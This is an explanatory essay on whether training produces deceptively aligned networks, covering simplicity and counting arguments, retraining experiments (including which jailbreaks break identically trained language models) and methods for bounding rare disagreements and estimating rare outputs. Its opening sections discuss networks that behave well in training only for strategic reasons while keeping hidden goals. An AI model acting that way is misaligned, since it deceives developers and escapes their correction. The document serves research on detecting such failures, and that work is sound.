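Deceptive networks trained separately can have different goals. In Hubinger's account of training with high path dependence, a network's early goals stop affecting its performance once it behaves well for strategic reasons, so training puts no further pressure on them to change. One run could produce a network that keeps a goal about gold coins, and another a network that keeps a goal about stamps. Both networks would fit the training data perfectly, and tests on ordinary inputs would find no difference between them.

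Hubinger has since become less worried about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2022 he gave a rough 70% probability that language modelling would eventually produce deceptive alignment if scaled up indefinitely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that misaligned goals from pre-training look increasingly unlikely. He worries there about reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may reward a model for acquiring resources and power. This changes which goals we should expect training to favour, but the general argument about simplicity is still disputed.

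### How much a goal costs

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, objected that the comparison counts the world model wrongly. To behave well in training, a deceptive network must fully represent the training objective and be able to refer to it when planning. An honest network can use the same representation and reference as its goal, so it needs no second copy of the objective, and its goal may be about as short as the deceptive network's.

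In the example above, both networks need the 10,000-bit description of what the developers want in their world models. The deceptive network adds 20 bits for its own goal. If the honest network can refer to the existing description in 30 bits, the gap falls from 9,980 bits to 10. Hubinger's worry about pointers partly answers this objection, because a pointer to almost the right thing would not be enough. But the gap would return to nearly 9,980 bits only if the pointer were nearly as long as the description. Kirk also doubted that it is easy to make a goal long-term, since the network must first be able to plan over long periods.

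In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a 2023 report on deceptive AI, Joe Carlsmith likewise asks how much complexity a goal adds once the network has a good world model. He distinguishes two measures of simplicity, the length of a program that expresses the network's algorithm and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it, and mostly uses the second. He also warns against calling one outcome "simpler" merely because it has a higher prior probability, since it would then be true by definition that training favours simple networks.

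Carlsmith first estimates how much capacity a network could save by not representing a concept at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity. But a deceptive network cannot leave the concept out, because deceiving the developers requires understanding what they want. The relevant saving is therefore only the extra capacity needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal.

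To estimate how many extra parameters an honest goal needs, Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2⁵⁰ concepts. Fifty bits are enough to number each concept, so an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an honest goal of average complexity takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He concludes that deceptive networks can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small.

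Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other work, as in the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, then 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But if training picks functions with probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is a function's complexity in bits, then being 50 bits simpler makes a function about 10¹⁵ times more likely. The same assumption has to be used for exceptions. Anyone who rules them out because 150 bits greatly lowers their prior probability cannot also dismiss the deceptive goal because 50 bits is a tiny share of a large network.

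Carlsmith also questions the second and third premises. In a real network, the goal may not be neatly separate from the rest of the network, and the additional reasoning that deception requires may take extra parameters, which would count against deception and could outweigh a saving of 50 or fewer parameters.

Carlsmith adds that the argument leads to an odd prediction. If training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes does not matter, a deceptive network should have the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", training an agent to collect gold coins could produce a network with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that goals related to the training tasks are simpler for the network to adopt, but this would also make the intended goal simpler, because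 it is central to those tasks.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope criticize a related argument, which they quote from Carlsmith's report. According to this argument, only a few specific goals make a network honest, while a great many could make it deceptive. There are therefore "more" deceptive networks that do well in training, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith set out this strict version but preferred a looser one, in which the many routes to deception are a reason to take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope reject both versions.

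Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸ functions from pairs to sums. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems leaves about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions, almost all of which are wrong on nearly all other problems. Networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems, although one would expect them to fail based on the count alone. Belrose and Pope conclude that one cannot use the number of possible functions to infer what training will produce, because nothing justifies treating those functions as equally likely.

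Hubinger agreed in the comments that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but said he had never meant that argument. He meant counting programs, as in his puzzle about the straight line, and counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalise. Belrose replied that favouring short programs is a substantial assumption, and that deep learning does not resemble Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Hubinger said he would happily count real parameter settings, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do so.

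Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, noted that Hubinger's formal version of the argument assumed that only one non-deceptive goal would do well enough in training. Many other goals might correlate with reward closely enough to do well too, and Hubinger accepted this point. Some of these goals might still differ from the intended one on rare inputs, so even a non-deceptive network might not be the one the developers wanted.

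Belrose and Pope draw a similar parallel for simplicity arguments. In this parallel, a preference for simplicity should lead a network to memorise its training data, because outputting a constant everywhere else is simpler than generalising. This parallel is weaker than the one about counting. In the addition task, naming a pair takes about 27 bits and giving its sum takes 14, so a plain table of 992 problems takes about 40,000 bits, far more than a program that adds any two numbers. A simplicity preference therefore predicts generalisation here. Because the parallel fails, the argument about goals has to be judged on its own premises.

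Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a network's program has a 100-bit field for its goal. If every setting of the field leads to deception and good behaviour in training, all 2¹⁰⁰ settings count. If an honest goal requires 60 particular bits, only 2⁴⁰ settings produce it. Deceptive networks are then 2⁶⁰ times as numerous, which is equivalent to the honest goal taking 60 more bits to specify. This equivalence holds only if every setting gives a working long-term goal and all settings are equally likely. Belrose and Pope dispute both conditions.

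One reviewer of their essay discussed the agent that went right instead of collecting the coin, noting that a later experiment fixed this by placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training episodes. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes replied that such an agent is far too limited to deceive anyone, and that a capable deceptive network would go to the coin wherever it was during training, so moving the coin could not expose it.

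*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) restates the objection using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats a different set of options as equally likely, and the phrase "random chord" does not specify which set to use. "Random goal" has the same problem, since the result depends on how one describes the space of goals.

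A commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost any such space, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author answered that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs again and again. Selection can make a rare property common, and counting possibilities does not show whether training does this for honesty. The author still thought that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train networks.

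Belrose and Pope also argue that real networks are biased against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a deceptive network must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the chance that such deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This bias does make sharp changes less likely, but it doesn't establish by how much, and a real opportunity to deceive might look very different from a training situation.

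They further argue that a network has no exact goal beyond its behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its environment are mostly flies, and they think there is no further fact about whether it is "really" after flies or dots. Natural selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks. A commenter pointed out that the situations likely to arise in training may not be those that arise later. Two networks can behave differently on an input that training never covered, whether or not we call that a difference in goals.

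## What happens when the same network is trained again

Researchers test whether separate runs learn the same function by training one kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. They have done this with image classifiers, language models, maze-solving agents and small networks built for neuroscience. Some compared the networks' outputs, while others compared parameters or internal activity, which are only indirect evidence about the learned function.

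### Evidence that runs end up alike

On ordinary test questions, retrained networks usually get almost the same score. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, compared three seeds in each of 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training configuration. Each test checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020. In a tenth of the combinations the gap was at least 0.160, and phenomena with lower accuracy tended to have larger gaps. Because these gaps compare scores, they don't show whether the seeds gave the same answers on individual sentences.

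The low-loss paths that Davis cited are older evidence and concern the parameters. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler and colleagues found such paths between image classifiers of several architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. The test loss also stayed about the same along these paths, although the test error rose slightly.

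Later work cited in *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) suggests that curved paths of low loss may connect most or all minima, so finding one would be only weak evidence that two particular networks are alike. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, like others, therefore use the straight line between the two networks' parameters. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its two ends. If the barrier is near zero, the two networks lie in the same basin.

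A network's predictions reflect the function it has learned more directly than its parameters do. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracks the predictions of many networks during training. A network's predicted probabilities for N images in C classes are a point in a space of N(C − 1) dimensions, which is 450,000 dimensions for 50,000 images in ten classes. Networks with different architectures, sizes, training methods and starting weights all stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface in this space.

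*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for the cause in linear networks, which follow similar paths and are easier to analyse. It argues that the low dimension comes from the task and not from a lack of flexibility in the networks. This is good evidence for the "regular" world that Davis described, in which the data largely determine the course of training, but weaker evidence about the final functions. The nonlinear networks in the 2025 paper all reached zero training error, so they had to give the training images the same labels, whatever they would do with other images.

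Davis's other example was that one network can use another's internal representations, the lists of numbers that hidden units produce for an input. Two runs may encode the same information but arrange it differently. For instance, one network's representations may be a rotated version of the other's. Moschella and colleagues, in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), removed this difference by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. Suppose one network represents a picture as (3, 4) and an anchor as (1, 0). Their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6. In a second network whose space is rotated by 90°, the picture is (−4, 3) and the anchor is (0, 1), but the cosine is still 0.6.

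### Similar representations without similar functions

*Not all solutions are created equal* later showed that similar representations do not reliably indicate the same function. It analyses two-layer networks without activation functions, for which one can work out all the solutions with the lowest training error. In simulations that moved at random through the solutions for two different functions, a standard test of representational similarity fluctuated between significant and insignificant results.

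In solutions with the smallest weights, however, the task and the data determine which inputs have similar representations. These solutions are also the least sensitive to random changes in the parameters, which may be why people so often find similar representations in trained networks. If so, the similarity reflects the networks' shared robustness as well as their shared task.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) examines model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combination is at least as accurate as the second network alone, researchers often conclude that the two networks capture similar information. Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the early layers of the colour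 network to the later layers of the digit network, and trained and tested the connection on colour patches. The combination was 100% accurate, compared with about 99% for the digit network on digits. Stitching even worked when they replaced the colour network's representations with random noise, as long as the noise formed ten clusters, one for each class.

The trained connection only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers already assign to the right class, which it can do whatever the clusters represent. This objection is weaker against the result of Moschella and colleagues, who combined networks without training a connection. But networks with the same representations can still use them differently, as the three-bit example showed.

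### Retrained networks on unfamiliar inputs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes underspecification, where many different networks do equally well on held-out data, from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. As an example of conflict, suppose doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they believe to be cancerous. A network that relies on the ink will do well in training and badly on unmarked skin, and retraining will produce another network with the same fault. With underspecification, the data are compatible with both a good rule and a bad one, so some runs may have the fault and others may not.

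D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection with different seeds. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned (continued training) one pre-trained copy of BiT, a larger classifier, on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. They then tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average disagreement rate between two networks in the same group.

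| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, only classes that ObjectNet also has | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Part of the increase on ObjectNet comes from the difficulty of its images. The ResNet-50 copies classified only 25.9% of them correctly and the BiT copies 52.0%, which leaves a lot of room for different mistakes. Differences in accuracy between copies are better evidence that they had learned different rules. On heavily pixelated images, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on ordinary images. On brightened images it was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on altered ones, so picking the copy with the best test score would not have helped.

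The same paper describes ten fine-tuned copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the copies were about equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease to a similar degree. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker, because sampling noise could explain most of the differences between copies on particular skin types.

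The contrast was even larger in language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer varied. On sentences like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Since each was wrong on about 16%, two copies could have disagreed on up to 32% of the answers. They disagreed on only 6.9% on average, so they made many of the same mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

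McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut: answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails when the subject and object change places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, but the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentences.

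*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that used syntax and those that relied on the shortcut in separate loss basins. Grouping the copies by their accuracy on the word-overlap sentences gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by basin. Low-loss paths can therefore provide some information about behaviour if researchers use a stricter test than whether any path exists.

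In a maze experiment from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background. Digital images store this yellow as full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find the line through either the red or the green channel. Both rules work in training, and neither is obviously simpler. The agents faced almost the same choice as in the three-bit example, where bits 1 and 2 always agreed in training.

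Ramanauskas and Şimşek then let the agents choose between a red line and a green line. About as many agents clearly preferred red as green, and many others had no strong preference. Those others had probably learned to use both channels, much like the average of the two bits in the earlier example. Only the seed differed between runs, but it determined the training mazes as well as the starting weights.

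Some differences were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A few retrainings would probably not have produced such an agent.

Separate training runs can therefore respond similarly even to unfamiliar inputs. McCoy and colleagues' copies gave similar answers to most kinds of unusual sentence, and brightening a picture affected the image classifiers about equally. The large differences appeared where rules that worked about equally well in training gave different answers, such as rules based on word overlap and rules based on syntax, or rules using the red channel and rules using the green.

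### A comparison of 150 language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether retrained language models fail to refuse the same requests. They started with 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own sources and filtering. An earlier project, DataDecide, had pre-trained three one-billion-parameter models on each recipe, using different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

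The researchers gave every model the same prompts, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and recorded how often the model did not refuse. This produced a list of rates for each model, one per prompt, and the researchers measured the correlation between each pair of models' lists. They corrected the correlations for the noise from using only 20 responses per prompt, so two identical models should score about 1.

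| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe but different pre-training seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes and different pre-training runs | 0.779 |

A new pre-training run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. On the main recipe, models of 150 million and 300 million parameters showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.784 and 0.770 across pre-training seeds. Replacing the safety data with other public data left the gap almost unchanged.

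Both sides of the earlier dispute can cite the correlation of 0.811. It would be close to zero if separate runs learned unrelated functions. Squaring 0.811 gives 0.66, so a linear prediction from one run's rates accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in another's.

The remaining third is a substantial difference, and sampling noise should not be the cause, given the correction. Suppose two models have the same average rate, and each model's rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across prompts. Their rates on a single prompt then typically differ by 30 × √(2(1 − r)) points, where r is the correlation. This is about 5 points for two models from one pre-training run, 18 for two runs on the same data and 20 for runs on different data. By this measure, a retrained model differs from the original almost as much as a model trained on other text does.

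The comparison across recipes also weakens the case that shared data cause the similarity. Models trained on different text still reach 0.779, perhaps because they share an architecture and safety training, and some prompts are easy or hard for all of them. The data mattered more for a model's overall failure rate. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in that rate, the pre-training run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are quite uncertain.

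Chang and colleagues also repeated one pre-training run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The correlation between models from these same-seed runs averaged 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for models from a shared run. Graphics processors do not always do calculations in the same order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences were apparently enough for training to produce a different model. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order did not detectably increase the correlation. A fixed seed therefore guarantees the same function only if the hardware and software also repeat every calculation exactly.

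The study covers one family of models with at most a billion parameters, so the correlations may differ in much larger ones. It also relies on an automatic judge, which missed some refusals. When two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, failures were again more similar between models from the same pre-training run, although the gap was somewhat smaller.

Repeated safety training produced near-perfect correlation, whereas fine-tuning alone produced large differences in the BERT experiment. Differences between the two procedures could explain this. The safety training taught the models directly when to refuse, and only the order of its examples changed. In the BERT experiment, the training examples did little to determine whether a model relied on syntax or word overlap, and each copy also started with new random weights in its final layer.

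### Common words, rare words and nearby images

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured how far apart these predictions are for models that differ only in their seed. They used PolyPythias models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size, and compared full probability distributions rather than only the most likely token.

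At the start of training, all the models gave every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they grew more similar as they learned how frequent each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The average loss fell throughout, so the models were improving at the task even while they moved apart.

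Models trained from different seeds ended up making similar predictions for frequent words and function words, such as pronouns and determiners, but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For infrequent tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than before training.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, combined the predictions of several models and measured how much lower the combined loss was than the models' average loss. With the averaging method they mainly used, this improvement is zero if all the models make the same predictions and grows as they disagree. As the models got larger, the improvement shrank in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. In the public families whose members differ only in their random seed, γ was between 0.138 and 0.200, so halving this measure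 of disagreement takes between 32 and about 150 times as many parameters.

Disagreement was higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas, written music and computer-checked proofs. It also shrank more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict. In a family of small character-level models, training on more data made little difference after an early period. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the error all the models share falls faster with size than their disagreement does. If so, larger models disagree less, but differences between runs make up a growing share of their avoidable error.

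Runs can also differ on images that are nearly identical to ordinary ones. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small classifiers on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test pictures, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel could alter the label. At ε = 0.007, the program succeeded on an average of 54.3% of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points.

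This contrast is partly a result of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy. The program also had only five minutes per picture. Failing to find a proof in that time does not show that a small change would alter the label, and some networks may just have been harder to analyse. But the differences between seeds were not due to a lucky choice of pictures, since networks that did well on the first 50 digits also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. In a second experiment, with photographs of frost on Mars, the differences between seeds were smaller and much less consistent between the two halves of the pictures.

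### How tiny changes separate training runs

To study when runs separate, Kwok and colleagues trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They then trained both on the same examples in the same order, with no other source of randomness. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a loss barrier between the final networks. Such a small change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

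Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because swapping hidden units can create a barrier without changing the function, as in the earlier example of |x|. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for a reordering of the units that would remove the barrier. The barrier did not fall, though they acknowledge that a better search might succeed. They also found that averaging the outputs of the original and changed classifiers gave better accuracy when their internal representations differed more. Averaging two identical functions would not improve accuracy, so at least some of the differences affected the outputs.

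In these experiments, design choices made the sensitive period shorter or milder but did not remove it. A wider, shallower network with a slower increase in the learning rate was more stable, yet changes at the very start still produced barriers. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from random weights, though longer pre-training sometimes made language models more sensitive during fine-tuning.

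Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of a shared start more directly. They trained a small language model partway, then continued training several copies on the remaining data in different orders. Sharing a fraction s of training reduces disagreement by a fraction of roughly 0.857 × s^0.445, compared with fully independent runs. Sharing the first 0.5% removes about 8% of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. Disagreement therefore keeps growing long after the brief period in which the image classifiers were most sensitive. However, the image classifiers received only one small change, whereas the language models saw their data in different orders throughout the rest of training.

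*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) offers a geometric explanation for this sensitivity. The basin of a result is the set of starting parameters from which training leads to it. A basin is riddled if every starting point in it has other points arbitrarily close by that lead somewhere else. To measure riddling, Ly and Gong estimated the probability that a change of size ε in the starting parameters alters the result. For small ε, this probability is proportional to ε^φ. If φ were 1, halving the size of the change would halve the probability. In a network with only four parameters, φ was about 0.013, so halving the probability would require a change almost 10²⁴ times smaller.

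They also trained a 12-layer network on handwritten digits, half of which had random labels. On a grid of about 65,000 starting points, training led to 1,772 different destinations, and φ was indistinguishable from zero. They then tested the effect of flipping the least significant bit of a single parameter at the start. Across all such changes, 60.7% of the networks reached the same destination.

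Training runs that end at different points in parameter space may still produce the same function. Ly and Gong distinguished these endpoints by which hidden units had gone silent, but two networks with different silent units could be reordered copies of each other. Their results show that predicting where training will end in parameter space can be practically impossible, but do not show how much the outputs will differ. Performance was similar across runs and close to the best they observed. They note that their theory does not predict how much accuracy will vary.

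### What makes separate runs more alike

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, varied the training conditions to see which ones make runs more similar. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward between steps, on four tasks, including storing bits in memory and tracking a position. They then tested how much the networks' behaviour varied on sequences twice as long as those in training, and compared their internal activity and weights.

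| Change in training | Behaviour on longer sequences | Internal activity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The sparsity and low-rank penalties are the most direct test here of whether simplicity leads to sameness. A sparse network has many weights equal to zero, and a low-rank network restricts its activity to a few main patterns, so both penalties favour a kind of simplicity. They made separate runs more alike, even on longer sequences, though the runs still differed. This supports the idea that a stronger preference for simplicity can make trained networks more similar.

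Larger networks sometimes vary more between training runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this variation arises because the test set is finite. The paper estimates that, over the whole distribution, the standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08 points. Runs of the smaller model thus had nearly the same true error rate, though not necessarily the same errors, while the true error rate of the larger model varied much more from run to run.

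Stronger feature learning, in which a network changes its internal features more during training, made the recurrent networks' internal activity more alike on familiar sequences. But it made their behaviour less alike on sequences longer than any in the training data. Huang and Rajan suggest that these networks fitted the training task too closely and so became very sensitive to changes in the input.

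## What testing can show about rare inputs

Retrained networks usually agree on ordinary inputs and sometimes differ widely on unusual ones. To test whether two networks compute the same function, one can run both on randomly drawn inputs and compare the outputs. Even if every output matches, the networks may disagree on untested inputs, and a short calculation shows how much disagreement could remain.

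### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the disagreement rate of the two networks. One random input shows no difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all show none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests find no disagreement, one can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, n tests would find no disagreement less than 5% of the time.

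A million tests with no differences put the upper bound on the rate of differences at 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the bound to one difference a day would take 3 billion tests with no differences, equal to three days of queries. A single difference in a million tests raises the bound to about 4.7 in a million.

The calculation assumes nothing about the networks, so it holds however complicated they are. Someone who already has good reason to think the networks are alike, such as a strong simplicity bias, can conclude more from the same tests, but that conclusion also depends on the reason.

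The rule also doesn't limit how much the networks can differ, only how often. A million random tests would have about a 14% chance of missing the narrow spike described earlier, however high the spike is.

### When use differs from testing

The 3/n rule requires independent tests drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the networks will receive in use. Tests written from templates can violate independence. Suppose a million tests consist of 1,000 templates with 1,000 variants each, and all variants of a template give the same result. The run then contains only 1,000 independent tests, so the bound is 3 in 1,000.

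Rare disagreements can become common if the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose two networks always disagree on one kind of input, which makes up one in ten million inputs during testing. A million random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. At a billion queries a day, the networks will disagree about 100 times a day if the distribution stays the same, but ten million times a day if this kind of input grows to 1% of queries. People who try to get around a model's safeguards look for such inputs.

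The bound still helps if one can limit how much the likelihood of each input changes between testing and use. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in use as in testing, the disagreement rate is at most 100 times as high, so a million tests with no disagreements give a bound of 3 in 10,000. The tests give no bound for inputs that had no chance of appearing in them.

### Searching for disagreements

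In random sampling, most tests use inputs where the networks agree. Differential testing, which runs several systems on the same inputs and compares the results, can be combined with a search for inputs where they differ. According to *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), DeepXplore was the first method to do this for deep networks. It adjusts an input step by step to make the networks' outputs differ more and to activate hidden units that other tests left inactive.

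DeepXplore needs access to the networks' parameters, which companies often keep private. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) works without that access. It uses another network to turn lists of numbers into realistic pictures. A genetic algorithm varies the lists and keeps those whose pictures make two classifiers disagree, favouring varied pictures. On eight pairs of similarly accurate classifiers, this method found four times as many disagreements on average as an earlier method with the same testing budget.

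The search should target disagreement between the networks rather than errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered 10,000 images of digits to fool a classifier, and only 18 of the images revealed a difference between the networks being compared.

A single disagreement between two networks refutes exact equivalence, but it doesn't show which network is wrong. A search that finds no disagreements doesn't give a 3/n bound on how often they occur, because it doesn't draw inputs from the distribution of interest. For the same reason, the number of disagreements a search finds doesn't show how often users would encounter one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two networks can differ on inputs that no efficient test can find.

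Researchers also look for differences in general behaviour between language models, an approach called model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) motivates this approach by pointing out that people write the usual benchmarks, which therefore cover only risks that someone has already thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a method based on the models' internal features with one that uses another language model to find the differences. The two performed comparably, and the second typically found more abstract differences. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to exaggerate the difference between two models so that rare behaviours appear often enough to notice.

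### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A search can find a rare failure without showing how rare it is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate how often rare outputs occur. They used small language models that always output the highest-scoring token, and asked how often a random input from a specified distribution would produce a particular token. The target tokens were so rare that random sampling would probably never produce them.

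This concerns one network at a time, but it also limits how often two networks can disagree about a given output. If one network produces that output on a fraction p of inputs and the other on a fraction q, then at most a fraction p + q of inputs produce it in exactly one network.

One approach is importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that are likely to produce the target and then corrects for this by giving them less weight. If it draws an input 10,000 times as often as ordinary sampling would, each occurrence counts 1/10,000 as much. Another approach splits the network's internal activity on each input into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. A thousand real inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the real inputs did. Both approaches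 gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where these estimates go wrong for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts as independent. If a part that strongly promotes the target always occurs with a remainder that cancels its effect, many of the artificial combinations could never occur.

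Their own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with varied copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If it keeps one state in ten at each of seven stages, the estimated probability is one in ten million. The copies follow a statistical model of the network's activity, so errors in that model can make the estimate wrong.

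When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than recombination in networks with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer network. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. They also note that earlier comparisons had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

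Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since tried to estimate such probabilities without running any inputs through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks means, variances and higher-order statistics that measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve.

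ARC tested its method on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that much computation, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below one in 5,695. ARC's method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1.8 in a million. It still beat the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

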